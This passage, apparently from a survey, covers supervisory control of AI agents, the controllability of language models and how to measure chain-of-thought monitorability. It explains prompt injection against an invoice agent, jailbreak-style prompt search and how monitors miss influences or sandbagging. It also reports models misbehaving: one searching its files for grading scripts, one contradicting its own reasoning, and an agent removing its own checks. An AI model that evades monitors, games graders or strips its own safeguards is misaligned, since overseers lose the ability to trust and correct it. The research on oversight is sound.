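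Adding a one-day deadline makes the confirmation rule a safety property, but the event that breaks it is the end of the day, which no supervisor can block. To enforce the rule, the supervisor would need to be able to force an event, such as an automatic reversal of the payment. Tong and Cai study supervisors that can force events, and give an emergency shutdown as an example. A stop button is therefore a different kind of control from a veto, which only blocks events. Hidden events complicate forcing too, because the supervisor must force the same events after all runs that look the same to it, and there is generally no single most permissive way to do so.

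All this assumes that the supervisor can tell which event has occurred. That is reasonable for "the agent called the bank" but not for "the agent paid a genuine supplier", which requires judgment. Ray treats such a judgment as a classifier that sometimes misses violations and sometimes blocks legitimate actions. If the agent's proposals do not depend on what the gate does, the information available to the gate determines the lowest possible rate of wrongful blocks for any given rate of misses. So when a rule depends on what an invoice means, testers have to estimate error rates instead of giving a yes-or-no answer about whether the supervisor can enforce it.

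In runtime verification, where software checks a program's events against a rule as the program runs, "monitorable" is a yes-or-no property of the rule, not a measure of how well a particular monitor detects something. A rule is monitorable if, after any finite run, some continuation would settle for good whether the program has followed or broken it. The confirmation rule is not monitorable for an agent that runs forever, since no finite record can settle it. "The agent eventually pays this supplier" is monitorable, because a payment settles it, but a supervisor that can only block events cannot enforce it.

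Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026), in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, use four verdicts for a rule during an unfinished run: satisfied for good, violated for good, satisfied for now and violated for now. While a payment is unconfirmed, the confirmation rule is violated for now. Their system, ContrAgent, treats each session as finite, so if the session ends without a confirmation, the violation becomes final. By then a gate can no longer prevent it, but a reviewer can still record it.

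A fault is diagnosable if, whenever it occurs, an observer becomes certain of it after a limited number of further events. *Diagnosability of discrete-event systems* (1995) introduced this approach to fault detection and compared it with observability. Suppose amendments are invisible but the bank's monthly statement shows which account received each payment. If the supplier's amendment changed the account number, an auditor can compare the statement with the approved invoice and establish that the agent broke the rule. A supervisor could not have enforced the rule, because the statement comes after the payment.

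### Secrets

A system is opaque if an outsider who watches part of its behaviour can never be certain that the system is in a secret state, because at least one non-secret state always fits the outsider's observations. Lafortune, Lin and Hadjicostis trace the idea to research on information flow in computer security and describe it as stronger than undiagnosability. Opacity requires every secret run to leave the outsider in doubt, whereas a fault is undiagnosable if some runs leave the observer in doubt.

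This puts opacity in tension with observability. In *On Prediction-Based Properties of Discrete-Event Systems*, Cui, Chen and colleagues (2025) contrast properties that require a user to learn enough about a system with those that prevent an intruder from learning too much. Suppose the company does not want other suppliers to know that it renegotiated an approved invoice. If those suppliers can read the same log as the supervisor, the company cannot both keep this secret and enforce the amendment rule, because enforcement requires a log that distinguishes an amended invoice from an unamended one.

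Even if the company gives the supervisor a private log, the supervisor's decisions may reveal the secret, since an outsider who learns that it blocked a payment can guess why. In *Opacity Enforcing Supervisory Control with a Priori Unknown Supervisors*, Cui, Ma and colleagues (2026) study an intruder who does not know the supervisor's policy in advance but overhears each decision. Their algorithm finds a supervisor that keeps the system opaque if one exists. If the intruder knows the whole policy in advance, they write, the general problem has been open for almost twenty years. A claim that a system is observable therefore has to specify who can observe it, because more observability is better only if the right people have it.

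### Supervisors for AI agents

ContrAgent applies some of these ideas to language-model agents. An engineer writes rules about tool calls in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about order, and software turns each rule into a small automaton. For example, a rule might require approval before any refund and limit the refund's size. The same automaton can block calls while the agent runs and check recorded runs afterwards. For safety properties, Xiao and colleagues prove that both uses identify the same violations as long as the rule's assumptions about the agent's surroundings hold. They report that ContrAgent is competitive with language-model judges and other guardrails on four benchmarks, with far less delay per call.

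ContrAgent blocks an action that would itself permanently break a rule. It does not check whether an allowed action could lead to a later violation that nobody can block, as the controllability condition requires. *Certified Execution Harness for Agentic AI* (Gu and Zhu, 2026) adds this check to the software between an agent and its tools. It models the agent's work as a Petri net, a diagram in which actions use up and produce marks. Each approval is one mark and each payment uses one up, so there can never be more payments than approvals. A mark can also carry the digest of the document it approves, which is the second repair for the amendment problem.

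The harness runs a proposed tool call only if the call matches a known action, a validator accepts its details, the necessary marks are present and the supervisor permits it. To compute the supervisor, Gu and Zhu start with every arrangement of marks that the net can reach and delete the forbidden ones. They then delete any arrangement from which an uncontrollable event leads to a deleted one, and any from which the run can no longer finish, repeating this until nothing changes. A safe, nonblocking supervisor exists if and only if the starting arrangement remains, and the procedure yields the most permissive one.

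Their proof covers every sequence of proposals the agent could make, including those of an agent that has fallen for a prompt injection. It carries over from the net to the running system under four assumptions, and Gu and Zhu show how a failure of any one can lead to an unsafe state:

- The net starts in the right state. It must not contain an approval that no human gave.
- Each real step matches the corresponding step in the net. This fails if the interface mistakes a command to delete the production database for one to delete a test copy.
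- The forbidden arrangements cover everything unsafe. The proof offers no protection against a leaked password if the designers left that out.
- Nothing bypasses the harness. The agent must not be able to call a service directly, and every relevant outside event must reach the harness.

The second assumption also requires that no outside event occur between the harness's check and the action. It fails if, for example, a supplier's bank details change just after the agent has consulted its policy. Gu and Zhu consider the interface the part most prone to error in practice. Their guarantee doesn't cover harmful content, so if a manager approves a fraudulent invoice, the harness will let the agent pay it.

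The most useful result comes from Gu and Zhu's model of an agent that releases software. In one version, a release finishes by itself once started, and an incident may freeze all releases at any time. The procedure showed that no safe supervisor could allow this agent to deploy anything, because a freeze might come after a release had started and, as with the automatic bank payment, nobody could then stop the release from going live. When Gu and Zhu added a separate publishing step that the supervisor could refuse, safe deployment became possible. They found the defect in the release process without testing any language model.

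The paper's simulation provides much weaker evidence. It used a script in place of a language model, with 10,000 runs at each setting, and varied how often an injected instruction made the script try to deploy immediately. The harness allowed no unauthorised deployments and completed every task. With a classifier that blocked only injected instructions, about 15% of runs ended in an unauthorised deployment even without injections, because the script sometimes proposed deployment too early without being told to. But the model makes deployment without an approval impossible by design, so the harness's result mostly confirms that the software follows the model. The test also included no incidents, and it never challenged the supervisor's own decisions, because missing approvals were enough to stop every attack. A real agent might also give up after a refusal, which the script never did.

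Gu and Zhu also prove that the most permissive safe supervisor is not always the most convenient. Suppose an agent is equally likely to finish a task directly or to first read a message that contains an injected instruction. After reading it, the agent proposes a forbidden action 99% of the time. The most permissive supervisor lets the agent read the message, which is harmless in itself, and then refuses each forbidden proposal. The agent needs an average of 51 model calls to finish, compared with two under a stricter supervisor that refuses to let it read the message. These figures assume that a refusal does not change what the agent proposes next, but the safety proof holds without that assumption.

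The supervisor in this harness always sees the complete arrangement of marks, and Gu and Zhu leave partial observation to future work. The harness therefore handles events that nobody can block, but its designers have to handle events that nobody can see, either by having them reported in time or, where possible, by binding approvals to documents.

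## Controllability of language models

Anyone with a language model's weights has its equations, but these have billions of parameters and are highly nonlinear, so nobody can apply Kalman's tests to them. Since 2023, a few research groups have instead used search or sampling to find which outputs people can make a model produce. *When control meets large language models* (Nosrati, Tepljakov and colleagues, 2026) describes the field as still fragmented, with no unified framework.

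The state is the text so far, including instructions, earlier conversation and anything else the model has read. The input is whatever somebody can add or change, usually a prompt but sometimes an intervention in the model's internal activations. The reachable set contains every output that some allowed input can produce from a given state $x_0$:

$$R(x_0) = \{\, y : \text{some allowed input takes the model from } x_0 \text{ to } y \,\}$$

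A model is controllable over a set of outputs if it can reach all of them from every starting text. For the invoice agent, the state would include the manager's instructions and the invoice the agent has just read. A tester might care about only two outputs, paying the invoice and not paying it.

### From meanings to tokens

*Taming AI Bots* (Soatto, Tabuada and colleagues, 2023) defines controllability over meanings, because most strings of words are gibberish and few people care whether a model can produce them. A meaning is a class of sentences that a classifier trained on human judgments treats as equivalent, so "pay this invoice" and "please settle this bill" could have the same meaning. A model that samples its words at random can produce almost any sentence with some tiny probability, so a nonzero chance of producing a sentence is too weak a test. Under the paper's definition, a model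 is controllable only if, for every meaningful sentence, some starting text makes the model produce it almost certainly and within a limited number of steps.

They conclude that chatbots are controllable in this sense, so a skilled adversary could steer one to any meaning. This conclusion depends on a postulate that a well-trained model, seen as a map from meanings to meanings, is practically one-to-one and leaves no meaning out. They call the postulate "the most fragile element of our analysis" and say that testing it is not feasible today. Ordinary refusals seem to contradict it, because a chatbot may give the same refusal to requests with different meanings, such as one for bomb-making instructions and one for a stranger's home address. Their conclusion remains a conjecture, because the experiments tested whether models can judge sentences as human raters do, not whether anybody can steer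 them.

The restriction to meaningful sentences also excludes attackers who are willing to type nonsense. In *What's the Magic Word?*, Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023) dropped this restriction and asked what a short prompt can achieve if it can contain any tokens, the words or parts of words that a language model reads and writes.

They first proved a limit for a single attention layer, the part of a model in which tokens exchange information. The layer's output at each position is a weighted average of contributions from all the tokens, so it splits into a part from the fixed text and a part from the prompt. If the fixed text pushes the output away from the target, the prompt has to cancel that push, and a prompt of $k$ tokens can push back only so hard. The target is unreachable if, at any position $i$,

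$$\|Y_{\perp}^{\,i}\| > k\gamma_i$$

The left side is the size of the misdirected part of the output when the layer's input is the fixed text alone. The factor $\gamma_i$ depends on the layer's weights, the fixed text and the maximum size of the prompt tokens' vectors. Doubling the length of the prompt doubles the threshold. The theorem may rule out very little in practice, because a model stacks many such layers with other operations between them, and because $\gamma_i$ grows exponentially with the size of some of the weights.

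For whole models, Bhargava and colleagues searched for prompts of at most ten tokens that, when placed before a Wikipedia passage, would make the model choose a particular next token. They tested Falcon-7b, Falcon-40b and Llama-7b, which are now mainly of historical interest.

| Target token | Share of targets reached | Models |
|---|---|---|
| The token that really came next in the passage | At least 97% | All three |
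| One of the 75 tokens the model rated most likely | At least 85% | All three |
| Any token, sampled evenly from most to least likely | 46% | Falcon-7b |

The first row comes from 5,000 passages of 8 to 32 tokens, and the second from 25 passages. In some cases, a prompt of four tokens or fewer made one of the least likely tokens the most likely. All these figures are lower bounds, because the search can miss a prompt that works.

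They also cover only one token of output, from models that always choose the most likely token. Longer replies are harder to control. These models give only one reply to each prompt, and there are more possible eleven-token replies than prompts of up to ten tokens, so those prompts cannot produce every such reply. Even for single tokens, changing the target outputs lowers Falcon-7b's score from 97% to 46% at the same prompt length. A controllability score for a language model therefore means little without a list of the outputs it covers.

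### Estimates from samples

A search can show that some prompt works, but not that ordinary requests do. *GenCtrl* (Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues, 2026) studies these requests with a toolkit that Apple released in January 2026. The tester chooses a distribution of inputs, a distribution of starting texts and a measurement, such as a score for how formal a reply is. The tester then divides the measurement's range into $N$ bands, draws $m$ random inputs and records which bands the replies fall into.

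If a band comes up with probability at least $p$, the chance that all $m$ samples miss it is at most $(1-p)^m$. The chance of missing at least one of $N$ such bands is therefore at most $N(1-p)^m$. Keeping this below a chosen level $\delta$, and requiring at least one sample per band, gives

$$m \ge \max\left(N,\ \frac{\log(\delta/N)}{\log(1-p)}\right)$$

With ten bands and both $p$ and $\delta$ at 5%, 104 samples are enough. The samples must be independent and the measurement must have a limited range, but the theorem assumes nothing about the model. When Cheng and colleagues tested the theorem on one model, about 40 samples were enough to reach the guaranteed confidence.

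To estimate the controllable set, the tester repeats this from $k$ random starting texts and keeps only the bands that came up from all of them. A band belongs in the true set if at least a share $1-\alpha$ of starting texts can reach it. A second theorem limits how much wrongly survives, as long as

$$k \ge \frac{\log(\epsilon\,\delta_C)}{\log(1-\alpha)}$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the error the tester will tolerate, and $\delta_C$ is the accepted risk that unrepresentative starting texts push the error above $\epsilon$. The experiments used $\alpha = 10\%$, $\epsilon = 5\%$ and an overall confidence of 95%. With ten bands, the two formulas require about 60 starting texts with 200 samples each, or roughly 12,000 conversations.

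The experiments used small open language models: SmolLM3-3B, Gemma3-4B and versions of Qwen3 with up to 14 billion parameters. In one task, a user asked for a story with a given level of formality and, after each miss, told the model its score. Without examples in the prompt, SmolLM3-3B, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B failed to cover the whole range of formality within five turns. With five examples, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B covered it, but SmolLM3-3B did not.

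Success on one task did not predict success on another. When the user asked for sentences with a given average word length, again with five examples, Gemma3-4B covered 61% of the range, SmolLM3-3B 18% and Qwen3-4B only 7%. Qwen3-4B often produced stock sentences, such as the one about the quick brown fox. Larger versions of Qwen3 generally did better, so the much larger commercial models, which the study did not test, may be more controllable than these results suggest.

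Feedback often failed to help. In one conversation, the user wanted a formality of 96.31% and Qwen3-4B produced text that scored 99.72%. Each time the user complained that the text was too formal, the model produced another version of "Kindly proceed to the designated location", which scored about 99.6%.

The negative results are weaker than they look, because the test is stricter than its definition. The estimate seems able to leave out a band that belongs in the set, although Cheng and colleagues write in a footnote that it never does. If 90% of starting texts can reach a band and the other 10% never do, the band belongs in the set, but the chance that it comes up from 60 random starting texts in a row is $0.9^{60}$, or about 0.2%. Even at 99%, the chance is only about 55%. SmolLM3-3B, for example, usually produced an odd or even number as requested but still failed the test for controllability.

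The positive results have a different weakness, because an outcome counts as reachable even if nobody asked for it. A die would pass as fully controllable because it can land on all six numbers, even though requests have no effect on the roll. Two image generators behaved almost this way. Their pictures covered the whole range of colour saturation, but the correlation between the saturation in the prompt and the saturation in the picture was below 0.1. The paper calls them "theoretically controllable" in its appendix but says in its main text that saturation is not controllable.

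Cheng and colleagues therefore also report how closely outputs follow requests. When asked for a given level of formality without being shown examples, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 missed that level by about 0.25 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. Random guessing would miss by 0.33. This error probably matters more for human control than coverage does, since a manager needs the agent to do what she asked, not just be capable of it.

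### Agents that change their own tools or goals

The guarantees above hold only for the inputs, measurement and starting texts that the tester chose, and they describe the system as it was during the test. An agent that can change its own tools or goals may later differ from the system that was tested. Eslami and Yu (2026), in *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems*, define agency as the authority to change parts of one's own control system while it is running. They define autonomy as only acting without outside intervention, which a system with completely fixed rules can also do.

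They distinguish five levels of agency, each of which includes the powers of the levels below it. For an invoice agent, the levels might look like this:

1. Everything is fixed, and the agent applies the same procedure to every invoice.
2. The agent adapts its parameters and keeps a memory, such as its note about a trusted supplier.
3. The agent chooses among existing tools and strategies, for example between paying an invoice at once and looking up the supplier first.
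4. The agent rearranges its own workflow, for example by removing the step that checks bank details.
5. The agent revises its goals, perhaps from paying on time to holding on to cash for as long as possible.

Eslami and Yu then ask when such a system is stable, meaning that it returns to its target after a disturbance. Let $\gamma$ be the rate at which it returns if the agent changes nothing and acts without delay. Each power that the agent uses takes up part of this margin, and the system is stable if some margin remains:

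$$\gamma > L_\theta\rho + L_d\eta + \beta\bar\tau + \frac{\ln \nu_\sigma}{\tau_\sigma} + \frac{\ln \nu_c}{\tau_c}$$

Here $\rho$ is the maximum rate at which the agent adapts its parameters, $\eta$ is the maximum rate at which it revises its goals, and $\bar\tau$ is the longest total delay from reasoning and tool calls. The average time between strategy switches is $\tau_\sigma$, and the average time between workflow changes is $\tau_c$. The other constants measure how strongly each of these disturbs the system.

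The inequality implies that designers should limit how fast an agent adapts or revises its goals and make it wait between switches, longer if its tools are slow. In a simulation without adaptation or delay, the formula required an average of 1.30 seconds between switches, and the simulated system became unstable below about 1.2 seconds. If adaptation used up half of $\gamma$, the required time would double to 2.6 seconds. An agent can therefore be stable when it uses each of these abilities alone but unstable when it combines them.

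Applying this to the invoice agent would be difficult. Eslami and Yu acknowledge that the constants may be hard to establish for language models, and their simulations used small systems of equations instead. The condition is also conservative, so a system that violates it may still be stable.

Stability is also different from controllability. A system that satisfies the inequality settles, but a manager may still be unable to redirect it. A very stable agent might even be harder to correct, if it recovers from her intervention as it would from any other disturbance. The hierarchy is more useful for deciding how long to trust a test. A reachable set measured on Monday may no longer describe a level 4 agent that removed one of its own checks on Tuesday, so testers would have to repeat the measurement or treat the workflow as part of the state.

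### Who holds the input?

The invoice agent reads text from at least two people, the manager who writes its instructions and the supplier who writes the invoice. Bhargava and colleagues note that the prompt can come before or after the fixed text, and that this is largely a design decision. For the manager, her instructions are the input and the invoice is part of the state, while for the supplier the roles are reversed. The same model therefore has a different reachable set for each of them, and a large reachable set is desirable only if it is the manager's.

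For prompts of four tokens or more, they used greedy coordinate gradient, a search method that other researchers had developed to find jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to produce what its developer trained it to refuse. The 97% therefore measures how well both developers and attackers could steer these models. The method uses the model's gradients, which someone who can only send prompts to a commercial model does not have.

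Random sampling would probably miss such an attack. At the toolkit's settings, an outcome counts as negligible if fewer than 5% of the sampled inputs produce it. Cheng and colleagues write that a target missing from the estimate is unreachable with probability at least $1-\delta$, but their theorem supports only the weaker conclusion that inputs drawn in this way rarely reach it. If the outcomes are "safe" and "unsafe" and one random prompt in a million produces the unsafe one, the formula requires about 3.7 million samples, whereas an attacker can search for that prompt without drawing at random.

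The finding that short prompts can steer a model almost anywhere is therefore compatible with the finding that controllability is fragile. A model could be easy to steer by searching through millions of nonsense strings but respond unreliably to requests in plain words. That would be close to the worst combination for governability, although none of these studies shows both in a single model on a single task.

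Soatto and colleagues offer a better starting point by giving the adversary and the designer separate inputs. The adversary tries to bring a chatbot into a toxic state in as few turns as possible. The designer tries to delay this while changing harmless conversations as little as possible. The number of turns the adversary needs can serve as the score. They argue that a chatbot trained without toxic examples would reach a toxic state sooner, because it would detect such states less reliably. The best strategies for both sides are hard to compute, and they do not expect a practical solution for real chatbots without much simpler assumptions.

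A tester could ask two narrower questions about the invoice agent. The first is whether the manager has an instruction that stops a payment whatever the invoice contains. Ordinary reachability would require only that some instruction works with some invoice. The second is whether any text from a supplier can make the agent pay an account that the manager has not approved. Finding such a text would answer the second question, but a failed search would leave it open because a better search might succeed. If a supervisor blocks payments to unapproved accounts and the agent has no other way to pay, the answer is no and no search is needed.

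## How much a monitor can tell from a model's reasoning

A supervisor can block a payment to an unapproved account without knowing why the invoice agent tried to make it, but sometimes the reason matters. If the agent pays a supplier three weeks early, it may have found a discount for early payment, or it may have acted on a line in the invoice that threatens a late fee. The payment looks the same in both cases. A monitor that reads the agent's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it acts, may be able to tell them apart.

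Researchers who study such monitors treat observability as a rate estimated from many runs. Guan, Wang and colleagues introduced the best-developed set of tests for this at OpenAI in December 2025, and released most of it with *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (2026). In their account, the reasoning has to contain the relevant information and the monitor has to interpret it correctly. They do not require the reasoning to be faithful, meaning that it reflects everything that went into the answer, because a monitor can fill in steps for which it has the same knowledge as the model.

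### What the tests consist of

In an intervention test, testers run the same problem many times with and without a change to the input. If the change alters the model's behaviour, they check whether a monitor can tell from the reasoning that it did. For the invoice agent, they might add the line "the director wants this paid today" and see whether the agent pays on the same day more often. If it does, the monitor judges from the reasoning whether the line influenced the payment.

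A process test uses problems the model can solve only by taking certain known steps, and the monitor has to find those steps in the reasoning. For example, an agent that correctly pays a yen invoice in euros must have used an exchange rate. These tests count only correct answers, because after a wrong one the testers do not know which steps the model took. They therefore measure how often a monitor finds steps the model took, but not how often it reports steps the model did not take.

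In an outcome-property test, the monitor predicts from a model's reasoning, without seeing the answer, whether the model did something that testers can verify from its output, such as cheating on a coding task it could not pass honestly. Of these tests, this is the closest to what a monitor does in practice, but it needs a model that misbehaves. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) used the one outcome-property dataset that OpenAI had released but could not report a score, because the model it tested never cheated.

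### A score for hits and false alarms

Sensitivity is the share of real cases that a monitor flags, and specificity is the share of other cases that it does not flag. Guan and colleagues use a score called g-mean², which *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) defines in its basic form as the product of the two. The name comes from the geometric mean, which for two numbers is the square root of their product. A monitor with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.8 scores 0.72. One that flags everything has a specificity of 0 and so scores 0, as does one that flags nothing.

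Many researchers would instead use F1, which combines sensitivity with precision, the share of flags that are correct. The blog post *CoT monitorability* (2026) explains that F1 depends on how often the agent breaks rules as well as on how well the monitor works. A monitor that flags everything has an F1 of 0.97 if the agent breaks a rule in 95% of test runs, but only 0.10 if the agent does so in 5%. Sensitivity and specificity don't depend on how common violations are, so testers can use g-mean² to compare a well-behaved model with a badly behaved one.

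But a manager who has to act on the flags cares how common violations are. Suppose 10 of the agent's next 10,000 payments lack approval. The monitor that scores 0.72 would catch nine of them and also flag 1,998 legitimate payments. A monitor with a sensitivity of 0.72 and perfect specificity would also score 0.72, but it would catch about seven and raise no false alarms. Most finance departments would find these two monitors very different, so anyone choosing between monitors needs to know their sensitivity and specificity as well as the product of the two.

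### Influence that nobody can trace to a single run

In intervention tests, the testers also do not know the right answer for any single run. Suppose the line about the director raises the rate of same-day payment from 40% to 80%. In 100 runs with the line, the agent pays on the same day 80 times, and without the line it would have done so about 40 times. At least 40 of the 80 payments are due to the line, but the testers cannot tell which ones.

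Guan and colleagues deal with this by giving full marks to a monitor that flags enough runs. Let $p_1$ and $p_0$ be the rates of the behaviour with and without the intervention, and let $f$ be the share of runs showing the behaviour under the intervention that the monitor flags. Then

$$R = \frac{p_1 - p_0}{p_1}, \qquad S = \min\left(1, \frac{f}{R}\right)$$

$R$ is the smallest share of those runs that the intervention can have caused, and $S$ replaces sensitivity. In the example, $R$ is 0.5, so a monitor that flags 45% of the same-day payments scores 0.45/0.5, or 0.9.

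MonitorBench, a benchmark that Wang and colleagues published in 2026, uses $S$ alone as its score. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) adopts the same score and explains that a monitor should get credit for the successes that only the intervention can account for. The intervention version of g-mean² also includes specificity, as Fu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Be Monitored*, set out:

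$$\text{g-mean}^2 = S \cdot \sqrt{T_1 T_0}$$

Here $T_1$ is the monitor's specificity in runs with the intervention that do not show the behaviour, and $T_0$ is its specificity in runs without the intervention. If $T_1$ is 0.8 and $T_0$ is 0.95, the monitor in the example scores 0.78. The difference between the two scores matters most for a monitor that flags everything, which scores a perfect 1 under the MonitorBench formula and 0 under g-mean².

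That seems to favour g-mean², but its specificity depends on labels that may be wrong. Suppose the line about the director makes the agent suspicious, so it holds the payment back. The line influenced the agent, yet a monitor's report of this counts as a false alarm because no same-day payment occurred. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues, 2026) leaves specificity out of its own score for this reason. It accepts the drawback that a model could get full marks by writing that everything influenced it.

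Fu and colleagues found a more serious problem with $S$ itself. What testers want to know is the monitor's causal recall $r$, the share of the outcomes caused by the intervention that the monitor flags. They proved that $S$ is only the upper end of a range:

$$\max\left(0,\ \frac{f + R - 1}{R}\right) \le r \le \min\left(1,\ \frac{f}{R}\right)$$

In the example, the monitor flags 36 of the 80 same-day payments. If the line caused 40 of them and all 36 flags fall on those, causal recall is 0.9. If all 36 fall on the 40 payments that the agent would have made anyway, causal recall is 0. A monitor could therefore score 0.9 without ever flagging a payment the line caused, and repeating the test, however many times, would not rule this out.

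The range narrows when the behaviour is rare without the intervention. If the line had raised the rate from 5% to 80% and the monitor flagged 45% of the payments, causal recall would be between 0.41 and 0.48. If the agent never paid on the same day without the line, causal recall would be exactly 0.45. Testers can remove most of the uncertainty by choosing behaviour that the model hardly ever shows by itself, such as giving an absurd answer that only a hint would suggest. Fu and colleagues say that a research note OpenAI released on 20 October 2026 contains equivalent bounds, and that the two groups derived them independently.

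The bounds assume that each run starts afresh and that the runs differ only in the intervention. An invoice agent that keeps notes between invoices would violate these assumptions unless the testers reset its notes before each run.

Testers can reach different conclusions depending on whether they report one end of the range or both. Fu and colleagues trained three small open models, in three different ways, to describe in their reasoning what influenced them, and had three monitors read the results. Averaged over 12 tasks, the score based on $S$ rose in all 27 combinations of model, training method and monitor, and the score based on the lower bound rose in 26. On one task, though, the score based on $S$ rose by 12.45 points out of 100 while the score based on the lower bound fell by 6.22, so anyone who saw only the first, which is the usual score, would have counted the result as a clear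 improvement.

### Effects that are only noise

All this requires knowing that the intervention had an effect. Guan and colleagues ran each problem 30 times with the intervention and 30 times without it. At first they kept every problem with a positive estimated effect, but an intervention that does nothing would still produce a positive estimate about half the time by chance.

This produced a false alarm about a frontier model in training. One of their tests measures whether a monitor can detect sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a test. Late in the training run the score appeared to fall, as it would if the model were learning to hide its intentions. When they read the samples, they found that the hint meant to induce sandbagging had almost stopped working. Many of the wrong answers were ordinary mistakes, and often differed from the wrong answer the hint suggested. The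 score counted it as a failure when the monitor didn't flag those runs, even though they contained no sandbagging.

They now split the runs of each problem at random, using 60% to decide whether the effect clearly exceeds the noise and 40% to compute the score. Using the same runs for both would favour problems on which chance had exaggerated the effect, and the exaggeration would carry over into $R$. They report no score if fewer than 10% of the problems qualify, which excludes the sandbagging results from about step 600 of the training run onward.

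Such filtering can mean that two models are scored on different problems, since an intervention that affects one model may not affect another. When Fu and colleagues compared a model before and after training, they avoided this by using only problems that qualified both times. That is harder to do for a dozen models from different companies, because few problems may qualify for all of them.

### Legibility and coverage

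Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, proposed a measure that is much easier to run and involves no interventions or misbehaviour. A language model grades a chain of thought from 0 to 4 on legibility and on coverage. Legibility is whether a person could follow the text, which must be in the same language as the request. Coverage is whether the text contains all the reasoning the person would need to reach the same answer.

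They grade the reasoning only when the model answers a hard problem correctly. On easy problems, the model may write a justification for an answer it has already reached, and when it answers wrongly, its reasoning may be confused in ways that reflect its ability more than its openness. To check the grader, Gemini 2.5 Pro, they deliberately damaged good chains of thought. Encoding the text sharply lowered the legibility grade, and deleting an important step lowered the coverage grade but often left legibility intact.

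All five models tested in 2025 scored very high. As a percentage of the maximum, average legibility ranged from 97.3% for Qwen3 235B to 99.9% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, and average coverage from 95.3% for Qwen3 235B to 99.4% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Averaging ordinal grades is fairly harmless when nearly every grade is a 4, but the averages would be harder to interpret if the grades varied more. Scores this close to the maximum also do little to separate good models from better ones. They are mainly useful as an early warning. If a developer changed its training methods and legibility fell to 80%, the developer would know that something had gone wrong.

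Coverage also measures something different from an intervention test. Suppose the invoice agent writes that the goods arrived, the amount matches the order and the payment is due, then pays. That reasoning is complete, and a person could reach the same decision from it, so it would probably get a 4. But if the agent never mentions the line about the director, and would have waited another week without that line, an intervention test would record a failure. Emmons and colleagues present their measure as a check on how models reason by default, to use alongside tests with models that try to evade a monitor.

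### Necessary reasoning can still leave things out

The restriction to hard problems reflects a wider argument about when monitoring works. According to this argument, if a model can solve a problem only by writing out its reasoning, that reasoning must appear in the text, where a monitor can read it. Bürger and colleagues accept that this holds for some of the reasoning, but they object that a model may need to write to reach an answer without needing to write about what a monitor is looking for.

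The researchers tested this by having Qwen3-8B, a small open model, assign patients to one of ten thyroid conditions based on 22 attributes from their medical records, such as age, sex and laboratory values. They deleted one attribute at a time and sampled up to 2,000 chains of thought with the attribute and up to 2,000 without it. To make sure the reasoning was necessary, they also forced the model to answer immediately and kept only the cases in which it then had less than a 1% chance of giving the correct diagnosis.

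In these cases, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct diagnoses, and an entry labelled "query on thyroxine" influenced at least 24%. The model almost never wrote that either had influenced a diagnosis. It often repeated a patient's attributes at the start of its reasoning, but the researchers counted an attribute only if the model went on to use it. They checked 498 of the judge model's labels by hand and agreed with 93% to 95% of them. On a second medical dataset, with 48 possible diagnoses, the model also tended not to mention the influence of sex and age.

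Their score is the same as $S$. Because $S$ is an upper bound on the true rate, a high value may overstate a monitor's performance, but a value near zero means that the true rate is also near zero, which makes the result here stronger.

The patient's sex influenced the diagnosis mostly through the model's reasoning, even though the text did not mention it, rather than through a single unwritten step at the end. To test this, Bürger and colleagues took reasoning that the model had produced without knowing the sex, found the point where the model settled on an answer, and only then inserted the sex into the record. Inserting it this late had about 7% of the full effect, and the figure for the thyroxine entry was about 14%.

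Bürger and colleagues suspect that monitoring will become reliable when a model has to spend many steps in a row on what the monitor is meant to detect. If so, a monitor would have a good chance of catching an invoice agent that works out how to split a forbidden payment across several accounts. It might well miss an agent that slightly favours suppliers with familiar names, because such a preference can influence every step without needing a step of its own. This is still a hypothesis. The experiments covered harmless tasks and models with at most 31 billion parameters. They took about 5,000 hours of computation on specialised chips, which helps explain why nobody has repeated them on the largest models.

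### The same reasoning, different monitors

A low monitorability score can come from uninformative reasoning or from a poor monitor. Fu and colleagues gave the same chains of thought to three open language models acting as monitors. The table shows each monitor's score out of 100 before any extra training, using a version of g-mean² that leaves out $T_0$.

| Model under test | Monitor: Qwen3-32B | Monitor: Llama3.3-70B | Monitor: GPT-OSS-120B |
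|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 69.1 | 60.4 | 75.9 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 69.4 | 59.5 | 73.5 |
| Mistral Small 3.2-24B | 43.3 | 48.1 | 45.8 |

Changing the monitor moved Qwen3.5-4B's score by more than 15 points, whereas no training method moved either Qwen model's score by more than nine. The largest monitor did best on both Qwen models, but the Llama monitor did best on Mistral's, so size alone does not determine which monitor is best. The choice of monitor also affects how much a model seems to improve. One training method raised Mistral's score by 30.5 points with GPT-OSS-120B as the monitor and by 9.2 with Llama3.3-70B.

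The score also depends on what the monitor can see. Testers usually compare a monitor that reads only the reasoning with one that sees only the actions and one that sees everything. In one of Fu and colleagues' tests, Qwen3.5-9B had to choose the main selling point for a VPN app that collects its users' data. The prompt included a warning that the model's promotion might suffer if it did not advertise privacy. The model reasoned that it had to refuse to put downloads ahead of honesty, and then advertised "Privacy and Security" anyway. The three monitors read the reasoning but not the separate answer, and they flagged the warning's influence in only one of their 12 combined judgments. A monitor that had also seen the answer could have noticed the contradiction.

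A model's reasoning can also show a monitor things that its actions don't. For the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), staff at the AI company Reflection read the records of several models on a biology task to see which ones were thinking about how it would be graded. Reflection's own model, Beam, searched its files for grading scripts, which a monitor could see from its actions. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash often speculated about the grader in its reasoning but rarely searched for anything, so a monitor that saw only actions would have missed most of that speculation.

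Guan and colleagues found that longer chains of thought are generally easier to monitor, so the same model may get a different monitorability score when its user asks it to think harder. The relationship is loose, since DiffusionGemma wrote less than the corresponding Gemma model on every test but was about equally monitorable.

### Recent results

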